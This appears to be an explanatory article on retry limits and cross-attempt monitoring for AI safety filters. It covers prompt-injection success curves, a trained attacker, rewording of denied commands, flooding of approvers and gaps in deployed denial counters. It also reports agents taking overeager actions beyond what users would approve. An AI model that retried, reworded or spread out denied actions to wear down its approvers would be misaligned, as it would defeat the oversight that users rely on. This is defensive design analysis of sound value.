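# Retry limits and monitoring across attempts, rather than request by request

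## How repeated attempts weaken a filter that judges each one alone

Many AI systems use a filter, which accepts or rejects a proposal before it is carried out. The filter may be a user who must approve a coding agent's file deletions, a language model that refuses to write malware, or a separate classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into categories such as allowed and forbidden) that screens requests against the provider's rules. The proposer is the person or AI system whose proposals the filter judges.

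The simplest filters judge each proposal without any record of earlier ones. A proposer who can try again after a rejection therefore needs only one approval across all attempts. For example, some accounts ask the owner to confirm each login with a tap on a phone. An intruder who can trigger that prompt at will may keep sending it until the owner taps "approve".

### Two settings and two kinds of error

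In the approval setting, the proposer is an AI agent that must get consent before certain actions, such as sending money or emailing outsiders. The filter is a person or an automated approver. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tests approval systems against the worst case, an agent that an attacker fully controls and that can retry, flood the approver with requests and open many sessions. In the refusal setting, the proposer is a person who asks a language model for help and can ask again if refused. The filter is the model or a classifier in front of it.

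A filter's miss rate is the chance that it accepts a given harmful proposal, and its false block rate is the chance that it rejects a given harmless one. Making a filter stricter usually lowers the first and raises the second. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers, and replaced the agent's own account of its pending action with a description that trusted software generated from the action itself. The models then caught 98% of attacks, up from 30%, which leaves a miss rate of 2%. They also refused 16% of harmless proposals that resembled attacks, although most of those refusals came from a placeholder left in the test material.

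Human approvers can do far worse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, paid 1,053 people to test its coding agent, Claude Code, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to make the default, and real owners may be more careful than testers with no project of their own at stake. Still, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work. Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, but such a high rate gives little reason to think users read them closely.

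To test refusals, Anthropic gave its models 61 coding requests that violate its usage policy and 61 that are sensitive but permitted, and ran each one ten times. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the test results published with the models in September 2026, reports that Mythos 5.1 had a refusal rate of 90.3% on the forbidden requests and a success rate of 98.4% on the permitted ones. Its miss rate was therefore 9.7% and its false block rate about 1.6%, before the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. The trade-off also appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, where Opus 5.5 helped most often with permitted security work and refused malicious requests least often of the models compared.

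### The cumulative pass rate

Call the miss rate q. The filter rejects one harmful proposal with probability 1 − q. If the proposer makes n attempts, each with the same miss rate and each independent of the others, the filter rejects all of them with probability (1 − q)^n. The cumulative pass rate, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is what remains:

1 − (1 − q)^n

A filter with a miss rate of 1% stops 99 harmful proposals in 100. If a proposer keeps trying, the chance that at least one gets through is 9.6% after 10 attempts, passes 50% at the 69th, and reaches 63.4% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. Improving the filter only delays this. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance reaches about 63% after 1,000 attempts instead of 100. Needing ten times as many attempts is a real obstacle for a person typing, but a much smaller one for software that can submit proposals all night.

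At the miss rates in the previous section, few attempts are needed to get past a filter. With the Claude Code classifier's 11% miss rate, ten independent attempts would have a 69% chance of at least one success. With the human testers' 86.4% rate, two attempts would have a 98% chance.

The chance of a false rejection also compounds over repeated proposals. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless proposals, a harmless proposer who submits 100 has a 63.4% chance of at least one rejection. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of bad intent in anyone who submits many proposals.

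### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the miss rate stays constant. Either assumption may not hold, so the result can be too high or too low.

A deterministic filter always gives the same answer to the same proposal, so resubmitting a rejected proposal unchanged gains the proposer nothing. Human approvers are not deterministic, and neither are language models as companies usually run them, because the models generate words partly at random. Either can approve a request after rejecting it earlier, even if the request hasn't changed.

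The formula also overstates the risk when the filter always stops some harmful goals. Suppose that half of all harmful goals have a miss rate of 2% per attempt and the filter always stops the other half. The average miss rate is still 1%, and the risk over the first few attempts is about the same. But with more attempts, the share of goals that get through at least once levels off towards 50%, because the other half never get through. If instead one goal in ten has a miss rate of 10% and the filter always stops the rest, the share levels off sooner, towards 10%.

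| Attempts | Every goal at 1% | Half at 2%, half never | One in ten at 10%, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 10.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

This holds for any mixture. Because (1 − q)^n is a convex function of q, spreading the miss rates around a fixed average can only lower the cumulative pass rate after the first attempt, provided that each proposer stays with one goal. This limit does not apply to a proposer who switches freely between goals. Even though the overall pass rate flattens, 100 attempts in the vulnerable half still succeed 87% of the time.

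An average miss rate does not show how much retrying helps. Mythos 5.1, for example, had a miss rate of 9.7% on 61 forbidden coding requests. If the model complied with each request at about that rate, ten attempts at any one of them would have a 64% chance of at least one success. If it always complied with six of the requests and never with the other 55, the average would be almost the same, but retrying would not help.

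A proposer that learns from rejections, however, succeeds more often than the formula predicts, because each rejection gives it some information about what the filter allows. If, for example, the miss rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every rejection, the chance of success within ten attempts is 43.5%, compared with 9.6% if the miss rate stays at 1%.

A filter can also get worse as it reviews more requests. In Anthropic's study, the human testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the testers' decline came from reviewing harmless requests. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar effect in simulation, where flooding the approver with requests succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, even against their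 reference defence, which includes flood limits. Their approver was a software model of a person, and they say the result is not evidence about people.

### Measured curves

Developers publish results by number of attempts mainly for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Here the outsider is the proposer and the model is the filter, which may follow the instruction or ignore it. Even for prompt injection, such results are scarce. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in 2026, and only Anthropic's, for Claude Opus 4.8, showed how attackers' success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta gave no breakdown by number of attempts.

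Most of the published curves come from Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs public competitions in attacking models. For the version of its benchmark that Anthropic used in September 2026, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had transferred well from one model to another, covering 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. An attacker got Claude Fable 5.1 to follow the hidden instruction 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 attempts and 1.0% with 15.

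The table compares this curve and several others with the formula, using the first-attempt rate as q. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Gray Swan changed its tests between these dates, so each row can be compared with the formula but not with the other models.

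| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

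Every measured value is below the formula's prediction, as expected if some cases are easier than others. The flattening is clearest for Opus 4.5, whose curve runs to 100 attempts. Among attacks that had failed ten times, each further attempt succeeded only about 0.65% of the time on average, compared with 4.7% for a first attempt. More than half of the attacks that succeeded within 100 attempts had done so within the first ten.

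For Fable 5.1, the gap may just be rounding. Anthropic counted five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and at that rate the formula gives 0.7% and 1.0%, matching the measured values. The match could be partly luck, because Anthropic's per-run rates for the older Fable 5 are about twice its published first-attempt figure, so the two averages evidently weight the runs differently. Either way, the formula is nearly linear at rates this low, and 15 attempts are too few to show a curve.

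A filter's miss rate depends on the attacks used to test it as well as on the filter itself, and a new set of attacks can more than double it. Schneier gives Opus 5 a 2.0% chance of being broken within 15 attempts. In the September card, the same model's score is 4.8%, on a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

Attack success rates also vary widely with the kind of task, which is direct evidence of a mixture. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, a 7.1% chance of being breached within 15 attempts. That figure averages 0.2% in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when the model operates a computer through its screen. The overall rate was 1.0% for the larger Opus 5.5 and 83.2% for Haiku 4.5, Haiku 5.5's predecessor, so the newer filters are much stronger than those of a generation earlier. The tasks differed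 even more for Claude Opus 4.6, for which VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. On a screen-based system, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 99% by the 24th.

The attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark are fixed in advance. To approximate an attacker that learns, Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade then made 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did, with and without probes, which are detectors that inspect incoming material for planted instructions. The last column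 shows in how many of the 40 scenarios at least one attempt would have succeeded if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. All rows are for models with extended reasoning on.

| Model | Probes | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | no | 9.26% | 31 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | yes | 2.05% | 18 | 39 |
| Opus 5 | no | 2.68% | 27 | 40 |
| Opus 5 | yes | 0.39% | 11 | 22 |
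| Sonnet 5 | no | 0.30% | 7 | 18 |
| Sonnet 5 | yes | 0.09% | 5 | 7 |

Nine scenarios remained unbroken after 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 without probes. If every attempt had a 9.26% chance of success, the chance of a given scenario surviving all 200 would be a few in a billion, so these nine were different in kind from the rest, at least for this attacker. The table also shows that judging each attempt more accurately can help little over a long series. Probes cut Fable 5.1's miss rate per attempt by a factor of 4.5, but the number of scenarios broken fell only from 31 to 18.

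Training made the attacker much more effective. Fable 5.1 had the best score of any model in the September card on the fixed benchmark, where coding attacks succeeded against it 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Shade, the trained attacker, succeeded in 9.26% of single attempts at its own coding scenarios. The scenarios differ, so the gap between these figures does not measure the effect of training alone, but a defender who used the benchmark figure in the formula would have badly underestimated Shade. Later models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic reports that fewer than one in 1,000 of the trained attacker's attempts worked against Haiku 5.5. Even a uniform rate of one in 1,000 would compound to an 18% chance of at least one success over 200 attempts.

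A score of zero needs the same caution. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the evaluator Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models with the Claude Code classifier switched on. If those attempts had been independent, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, at least one of 500 attempts would succeed about 87% of the time. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so the attempts were not independent and the true upper bound is higher. Willison (2026) similarly cautioned, about a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed, that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

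### What a limit can change

Anthropic describes the conditions of its Shade tests as deliberately permissive, in part because repeated attempts increase a real attacker's chance of detection. They do so only where someone counts the attempts, because a filter that keeps no record of earlier proposals treats the two-hundredth attempt exactly like the first.

A limit can cap the number of attempts, which limits n. Some coding agents do this by counting blocked actions and returning control to the user after several. A limit can instead send a proposer with several rejections to a different or stricter reviewer, so that the old miss rate no longer applies. Or it can use a monitor that judges the attempts together, reading the tenth request in light of the previous nine. Only joint judgement can also catch a harmful task divided into requests that each look acceptable alone, because such a task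 may never produce a rejection to count. All three measures first need a rule for which proposals belong to the same series.

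## Deciding what counts as another attempt

A rule for grouping proposals has to specify whose attempts to add together, which proposals count as the same, what period the count covers, and what resets it. If the grouping is too narrow, retries look like first attempts and the limit never takes effect. If it is too broad, the limit also applies to people and agents who accepted a refusal and returned with a better proposal.

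### Whose attempts to count

The smallest unit in common use is the turn, the work an agent does between one message from its user and the next. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a reviewer model that approves or denies risky actions by the coding agent Codex, describes counting denials within a single turn. This suits an agent stuck in a loop but does little against one that keeps trying over many turns, because the count resets to zero each turn.

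Sessions last longer, but a proposer may be able to open new ones. Kodathala and colleagues' reference defence therefore limits calls within each session and caps the number of approvals waiting for one user across all sessions. Their flooding test ran inside a single session, so it does not show how much the per-user cap adds.

Counting by account covers every session, provided that opening another account takes money or effort. Counting by organisation also covers colleagues or agents working on the same task, but it adds together everyone's false rejections. Suppose a limit takes effect at three rejections and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless proposals, independently of each other. A harmless person who submits 100 proposals in a day has a 7.9% chance of reaching the limit. If ten such people share one count, the chance that they reach the limit is 99.7%.

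A system can also count attempts by the action proposed rather than by who proposed it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint for agent actions that gives every copy of an action the same decision, whichever worker submits it. In the developer's own test, 64 workers sent a million duplicates of one action, and all received the same decision. This approach works without identifying the requester, but it requires a reliable way to tell whether two proposals are the same.

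### Which proposals count as the same

A retry limit can count every rejection, without testing whether a proposal is another attempt at an earlier one. Harmless proposers then accumulate false rejections from unrelated work, as in the calculation above. Counting only rejections of the same proposal avoids this, but it also restarts the count when a harmful proposer moves to a new goal. A designer may want both counts, with a higher limit on the total.

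To compare the possible tests, suppose a coding agent asks to run `rm data.csv` in the folder `/home/ana/project`. The approver refuses because the file is the only copy of the data. The agent then proposes `unlink /home/ana/project/data.csv` and, after another refusal, `find /home/ana/project -name data.csv -delete`, both of which would delete the same file.

**Identical requests.** The simplest test compares the text of the requests. It treats the three commands as three first attempts, so a limit on repeats never takes effect.

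Exact matching still catches much ordinary repetition. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a guardrail for tool-using agents whose rules were verified with Lean, a program for checking proofs. When the guardrail gave no reason for its denials, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls that amounted to only 141 distinct actions. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in six small language models, though there the repeated calls had failed rather than been blocked. The failed call was never the model's most likely next output before the call and its error message entered the transcript, but it was on 19% of the test items afterwards. Most of this effect came from the models' tendency to copy the call's text, and little came from the error message. At least in small models, then, an exact repeat is weak evidence of intent.

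Counting only exact repeats can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Gumaan tried preventing models from producing any string that had already failed, which necessarily reduces exact repeats to zero. To find the repeats that remained, Gumaan parsed each call, sorted its named arguments, and counted again.

**Identical effects.** A stronger test ignores the wording and compares what the actions would do. Software first reduces each call to a standard description, such as "delete, `/home/ana/project/data.csv`". It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same whenever the description is the same. In Fatmi's example, three versions of one email call produce the same hash despite differences in field order, a stray space and an empty field.

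Tidying alone won't make the three delete commands match, because they call different programs. *AIRGuard* (2026), which checks agents' actions before they run, translates tool names into a fixed vocabulary of capabilities, so that equivalent operations get the same label. It also records the target, the expected effect and the document or other resource that led the agent to propose the action. A retry counter would have to leave that resource out of the hash, or the same deletion would count as new whenever a different document prompted it.

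*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such descriptions work. It aimed to stop an agent from using one approval twice, for example by repeating a payment after losing the confirmation message. The paper identifies an action by its user, operation, arguments and target. It records the session separately, so the same action in a new session still counts as a repeat. On 324 pairs of calls with the same effect, rules written for each tool cut missed matches from 13.9% (about 45 pairs) to 0.9% (3 pairs). The rules wrongly matched none of the 324 pairs with different effects.

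Those pairs covered 27 tools. Calls to a general-purpose shell are harder to compare. The `find` command above, for example, deletes every file called `data.csv` in the folder and its subfolders, so its effect depends on which files are there when it runs. Xu and colleagues reject a call whose effect is ambiguous rather than guess at its identity, which is safe but adds false rejections.

Not every effect hash would link the three commands. Kodathala and colleagues hash a description that keeps the tool's name and the exact list of words in a shell command, so `rm` and `unlink` would get different hashes. They designed it to tie an approval to one action, and a narrow match is the cautious choice there because permission for one command should not extend to another. Rejections call for a broader match, because a refusal to delete the file should cover every way of deleting it. OpenAI's Codex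 treats the two differently. After a denial, it tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. If the user overrides the denial, the override covers only the exact action, for one retry. But the instruction about workarounds works only if the agent follows it, so it cannot replace a count that the agent does not control.

Effect matching works only when there is an action to describe. A request to a chatbot for forbidden information involves only text, and the same request can take many forms. A similarity test turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that similar inputs lie close together. It then compares that vector with stored vectors from earlier requests.

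The method comes from work on defending image classifiers. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture can submit thousands of slightly altered copies and learn from the answers. The copies may look suspicious only when seen together. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, kept a history of each user's queries and measured the average distance from each new image to its 50 nearest neighbours in that history. If the distance fell below a threshold, the system reported an attack and could close the account. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one set off an average of 6,377 detections and the other 288. An attacker who lost an account at each detection would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to get one picture mislabelled.

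Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images submitted in random order. Even then, false alarms would add up for someone who submits many unrelated images, and a person who uploads many edits of one photograph would presumably trigger many more. The detector also cannot flag anything until it has 50 earlier queries to compare. That delay hardly matters for attacks on image classifiers, which take thousands of queries, but it would be far too long for a language model whose safeguards may fail within ten attempts. Comparing each query with fewer neighbours would allow earlier detection but require a tighter threshold to keep the same false alarm rate.

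*Blacklight* (2020) criticised this design because the encoder was hard to train beyond small datasets, and because comparing queries took so much computation that the system cleared its history after each detection. Blacklight compares hashes instead. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), adaptive attackers later weakened detectors of both kinds. Its proposed detector therefore also looks for patterns in the classifier's successive answers.

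The 2026 designs for language-model agents described above compare effects rather than vectors. Codex adds a reviewer model that typically receives earlier messages and relevant tool calls along with the pending action, so it could in principle recognise a reworded retry. OpenAI's documentation gives no figures for how often it does.

The table applies the three tests to proposals that might follow the refusal of `rm data.csv`. The similarity entries are only likely outcomes, because they depend on the encoder and the threshold.

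| Next proposal | Retry or revision? | Identical request | Identical effect | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `unlink` with the full path | Retry | Missed | Matched | Probably matched |
| `find` with `-delete` | Retry | Missed | Matched if the software can tell which files it would delete | Uncertain |
| Copy the file to a backup folder | Revision | New | New | Possibly matched by mistake |
| `rm data.csv` again, after the owner confirms that a backup exists | Revision | Matched by mistake | Matched by mistake | Matched by mistake |

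All three tests fail on the last proposal, because only the circumstances have changed.

### The same question in the House of Commons

The British House of Commons has a rule against putting the same question twice, and in March 2019 its Speaker, John Bercow, applied it to the government's agreement on leaving the European Union. The House, which acts as the filter here, had already rejected the agreement twice, the second time by 149 votes on 12 March. Six days later, Bercow ruled out a third vote on the same proposition. According to DW's *UK speaker blocks third vote on Brexit deal*, the rule had last been used in 1920.

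Parallel Parliament's *Speaker’s Statement Debate* (2019), a transcript of Speaker John Bercow's ruling, quotes *Erskine May*, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, which bars a motion that is "the same, in substance" as one the House has already decided in that session. The guide notes that members had tried to get round the rule with "verbal alterations", and leaves the final judgement to the Speaker. PoliticsHome's *What the Brexit bombshell dropped by John Bercow means for Theresa May* quotes the rule's purpose, which is to avoid contradictory decisions. The rule also protects the House from being worn down by repeated votes. Members had complained to Bercow about having to vote repeatedly on the same fundamental proposition.

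A new motion therefore had to propose something different. The New European reported that Bercow had allowed the vote of 12 March because the deal had undergone legal changes since the first vote and the government had published three new documents. Cram (2019), in *May vs Erskine May*, quotes him as saying that the March ruling set a test for the government to meet and was not his last word. On 29 March the government put a narrower motion to approve the withdrawal agreement without the accompanying political declaration on future relations. Bercow accepted this as a different question, and the House rejected the motion.

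It was less clear whether changed circumstances could also justify another vote. According to Parallel Parliament, when a member argued in March that only changes to the motion mattered, Bercow replied that the test was the motion's substance and that a judgement would depend on the context. In October he refused to let the government bring back a motion two days after the House had dealt with it. According to UK Parliament's account of that decision, a returning motion must differ in content or come in changed circumstances.

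An agent's second request can be legitimate for the same reason. In the *LEANGUARD* tests, some denied agents looked up a missing fact or obtained the user's confirmation, then made the call again. When the guardrail explained its denials, such recoveries rose from 34 to 48 across all models, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions. A rule that automatically refused any action matching a denied one would have blocked them. Fatmi's system avoids this by tying each decision to both the action and the state of the agent's surroundings, so the same action can get a different decision when the state changes. But something in an agent's surroundings changes almost constantly. If any change allowed a new decision, almost nothing would count as a retry, so the recorded state should include only the facts that the refusal depended on.

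The Commons can use a broad test because the penalty is mild. Parallel Parliament records that when Bercow was asked about sanctions, he said he knew of none except keeping the motion off the agenda. If he wrongly stopped a government's motion, the government could change it and return. Likewise, a filter can accept loose matches if it only sends matched proposals to another reviewer, but it needs much stronger evidence that two proposals are the same if it suspends accounts.

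### How long the count lasts

The Commons rule against putting the same question again applies only within one session of Parliament. In October 2019 the MP Harriett Baldwin asked whether the government could put the question of 29 March again now that the previous session had ended, according to Parallel Parliament. Under the wording in *Erskine May*, a new session removes the restriction.

Software can count over a fixed time or a fixed number of events. One of Kodathala and colleagues' limits requires a new approval once a user's agent has made five changes or spent 200 dollars within a 600-second window. Codex counts over a set number of recent reviews.

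With a short window, a limit controls the rate of attempts more than their number. Suppose a filter allows three rejections in ten minutes, then refuses everything until the next ten minutes begin. A proposer can still make 432 failed attempts a day. At a miss rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 432 attempts succeeds is 98.7%. With only three attempts a day, the chance would be 3.0%. A long window, however, lets false rejections accumulate. If 1% of harmless proposals are rejected, a harmless person who submits 100 a day has a 7.9% chance of at least three false rejections in one day, but a 99.7% chance over ten days.

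In Codex, any outcome other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. This spares an agent that has returned to acceptable work, but one that mixes harmless requests with harmful ones may never build up a run of denials. Codex therefore also counts denials across its window of recent reviews, and an approval does not clear that count.

Chen and colleagues could clear the record after a detection because they expected the provider to close the account. If the proposer stays or returns under another name, the system has to detect the series all over again. *Blacklight* reports that, for this reason, their detector caught only a small share of the queries in an attack.

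Technical failures should not add to the count. In 10,152 runs, Xu and colleagues gave agents uncertain results, such as a timeout or a lost confirmation, and the agents proposed the same effect again in 39.8% of those runs. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout does not show that an action is unsafe.

### What the record costs

Every test requires the filter to store something about earlier proposals. Hashes take the least space. A common type is 32 bytes however long the description is, so a million of them fill 32 megabytes. Checking is also fast. Fatmi's system typically took about two milliseconds to standardise an action, decide on it and record the result. The larger burden is writing and maintaining the rules that translate each tool's calls into effects.

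Hashes hide the original text imperfectly, because someone who obtains the record can hash likely descriptions, such as the deletion of a well-known file, and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Similarity matching takes more storage and computation because the system compares each new request with many old ones. Chen and colleagues warned that keeping full copies of queries would be expensive and that holding them longer than necessary would put users' privacy at risk. Their encoder reduced each small image from 3,072 values to 256, but the vectors still carry information about the content. Vectors from different encoders are not comparable, so a provider that replaces its encoder must discard the old history unless it kept the original requests and can encode them again.

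A reviewer that uses context to judge whether a request repeats an earlier one needs the conversation itself, which is the most revealing record. By default, Codex stores transcripts of its review sessions in a folder on the user's computer. A provider that stored such transcripts on its own servers would hold a detailed record of its users' work, and would have to keep that record longer if it counted attempts over a longer period.

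Storing only rejected proposals reduces all these drawbacks. At a false block rate of 1%, a harmless person who submits 100 proposals a day leaves about one entry a day instead of 100. A record of rejected proposals is enough to enforce a limit on rejections, but catching a task divided into acceptable proposals also requires a record of accepted ones.

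## Setting a cap on rejected attempts

An attempt cap limits how many rejections a proposer may collect before the system asks a person, stops the agent, or refuses everything from that proposer for a time (a lockout). A low cap gives a harmful proposer fewer chances, but it also stops more harmless proposers, because false rejections count towards the same limit.

### The largest cap that meets a target

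Suppose the designer wants the cumulative pass rate to stay at or below a target L. For a miss rate of q, a cap of k rejections and independent attempts, the target requires

1 − (1 − q)^k ≤ L

which is the same as (1 − q)^k ≥ 1 − L. Taking logarithms gives k ln(1 − q) ≥ ln(1 − L). Because ln(1 − q) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

k ≤ ln(1 − L) / ln(1 − q)

The largest cap is this value rounded down. With a miss rate of 1% and a target of 10%, the formula gives 10.5, so the filter can allow 10 rejections.

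| Miss rate | Target 5% | Target 10% | Target 20% | Target 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | none | none | 1 | 3 |
| 7% | none | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2% | 2 | 5 | 11 | 34 |
| 1% | 5 | 10 | 22 | 68 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 105 | 223 | 692 |

"None" means that a single attempt already exceeds the target, so no cap can help and the designer needs a better filter or a second approval for every proposal. When both rates are small, the cap is roughly L/q.

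A designer who inherits a cap can turn the formula round and ask how good the filter has to be:

q ≤ 1 − (1 − L)^(1/k)

To meet a 10% target, the miss rate can be at most 3.5% with a cap of 3, 1.0% with a cap of 10, and 0.5% with a cap of 20.

### What the cap costs a harmless proposer

The chance of stopping a harmless proposer depends on the false block rate and on how much work the proposer does. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow most risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in early 2026 the classifier missed 17% of overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Overeager actions are meant to help the user but go further than the user would approve, for example by using a password the agent happened to find.

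The table applies these rates to caps of different sizes, assuming errors are independent. The last two columns give the chance that a harmless agent reaches the cap in a session of 200 reviewed actions, first if the system counts all rejections and then if it counts only consecutive ones.

| Cap | Harmful action passes before the cap | Harmless session reaches cap, all rejections | Harmless session reaches cap, in a row |
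|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| 2 | 31.1% | 19.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 42.8% | 4.7% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 60.6% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 20 | 97.6% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

Stopping at the first rejection is safest, but it would end more than half of these harmless sessions. Anthropic gives this as a reason for letting the agent continue after a block. A false block then leads to one retry, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

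A cap of three consecutive rejections will almost never affect a harmless agent, because its next action after a false block will nearly always pass. A cap on total rejections also catches agents that do ordinary work between attempts, but it has to be higher because false blocks accumulate.

The cap also affects how strict the filter should be. Auto mode's classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons at length about anything it has flagged. Anthropic found that the quick stage alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With a cap of three blocks in a row, using that stage alone would cut the harmful action's chance of getting through from 42.8% to 18.5%. A harmless agent would hit three false blocks in a row about once every 1,800 actions, instead of once every 16 million. That might be acceptable, but the filter would also block one in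 twelve of the agent's harmless actions, and the agent would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions instead of 5,000.

### Two deployed counters

Claude Code and Codex both combine a low limit on consecutive rejections with a higher limit on rejections overall.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive limit | 3 blocks | 3 denials |
| Overall limit | 20 blocks in a session | 10 denials in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
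| What clears the consecutive count | Any allowed action | Any outcome other than a denial |
| What clears the overall count | Reaching the limit of 20 | A new turn; old reviews also drop out of the window |
| At either limit | Auto mode pauses and the user decides | Codex warns the user and aborts the turn |

In Claude Code, the user cannot change either threshold. Approving the action in the prompt switches auto mode back on, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation as of September 2026. The overall count also resets to zero after it triggers a prompt. The limit of 20 therefore guarantees that a person looks at one action for every 20 blocks, but it does not cap the total number of blocks in a session. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, human review was a weaker filter than the classifier.

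The design depends on someone being there to answer, and there may be no one in a run started with the `-p` option, which takes one instruction and works without further input. Anthropic originally had Claude Code end such a run at the threshold. This had changed by September 2026, and Anthropic's later documentation keeps the new behaviour. Unless the developer has supplied a tool that answers permission prompts, the blocked action does not run and Claude keeps working. Blocked actions never run anyway, so if the classifier keeps judging later actions as before, reaching the threshold does not reduce the agent's attempts, and the cumulative pass rate is the same as with no cap. Someone who leaves Claude Code running unattended should therefore add a separate program that counts the blocks and ends the run.

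In the September version, Claude Code had a much stricter rule for network connections. Once the classifier refused a request to connect to a host, Claude Code reused that refusal for the rest of the turn, or for the rest of the run when no user was present. This amounts to a cap of one rejected attempt per host, because asking again could not change the result. The rule works for hosts because an address and port identify the request exactly. In later versions, the classifier reviews the hosts together with each command that needs them.

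Codex ends the turn after a run of denials, so the agent cannot continue until the user sends another message. OpenAI calls this a circuit breaker. Ordinary work seems to stay far below its limits. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer denied seven of those 720, and the limit of ten denials in 50 reviews is about 20 times that rate. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

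Because the window is rolling, a turn with nine denials in every 50 reviews never reaches the limit, even though it would contain 90 denials if it ran to 500 reviews. Audits of such a window should therefore also check the total number of denials in long turns. Claude Code's overall count doesn't have this gap, because blocks stay in the count until it triggers a prompt.

### The caps at published error rates

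If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, a harmful action would get through before three straight blocks 42.8% of the time, and before 20 blocks 97.6% of the time. The probability of three false blocks in a row would be 0.004³, or 6.4 in 100 million. On these figures, the consecutive limit could be stricter before it inconvenienced harmless users, while the limit of 20 barely restrains a persistent agent.

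The 17% is uncertain. Anthropic measured it on 52 real actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. About nine of them got past the classifier. If we treat the 52 as a random sample, the 95% range is roughly 9% to 30%, and the chance of passing before three blocks ranges from 26% to 65%. The false block rate was measured on much more data, 10,000 actions from employees' everyday use.

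Miss rates are lower in newer tests. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the August 2026 study with human testers. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so the improvement did not come only from learning the examples.

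Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions. The second figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when the test also includes deletions and tampering, though the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the additional cases it allowed were not serious.

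| Filter and test | Miss rate | Passes before 3 straight rejections | Passes before the overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|
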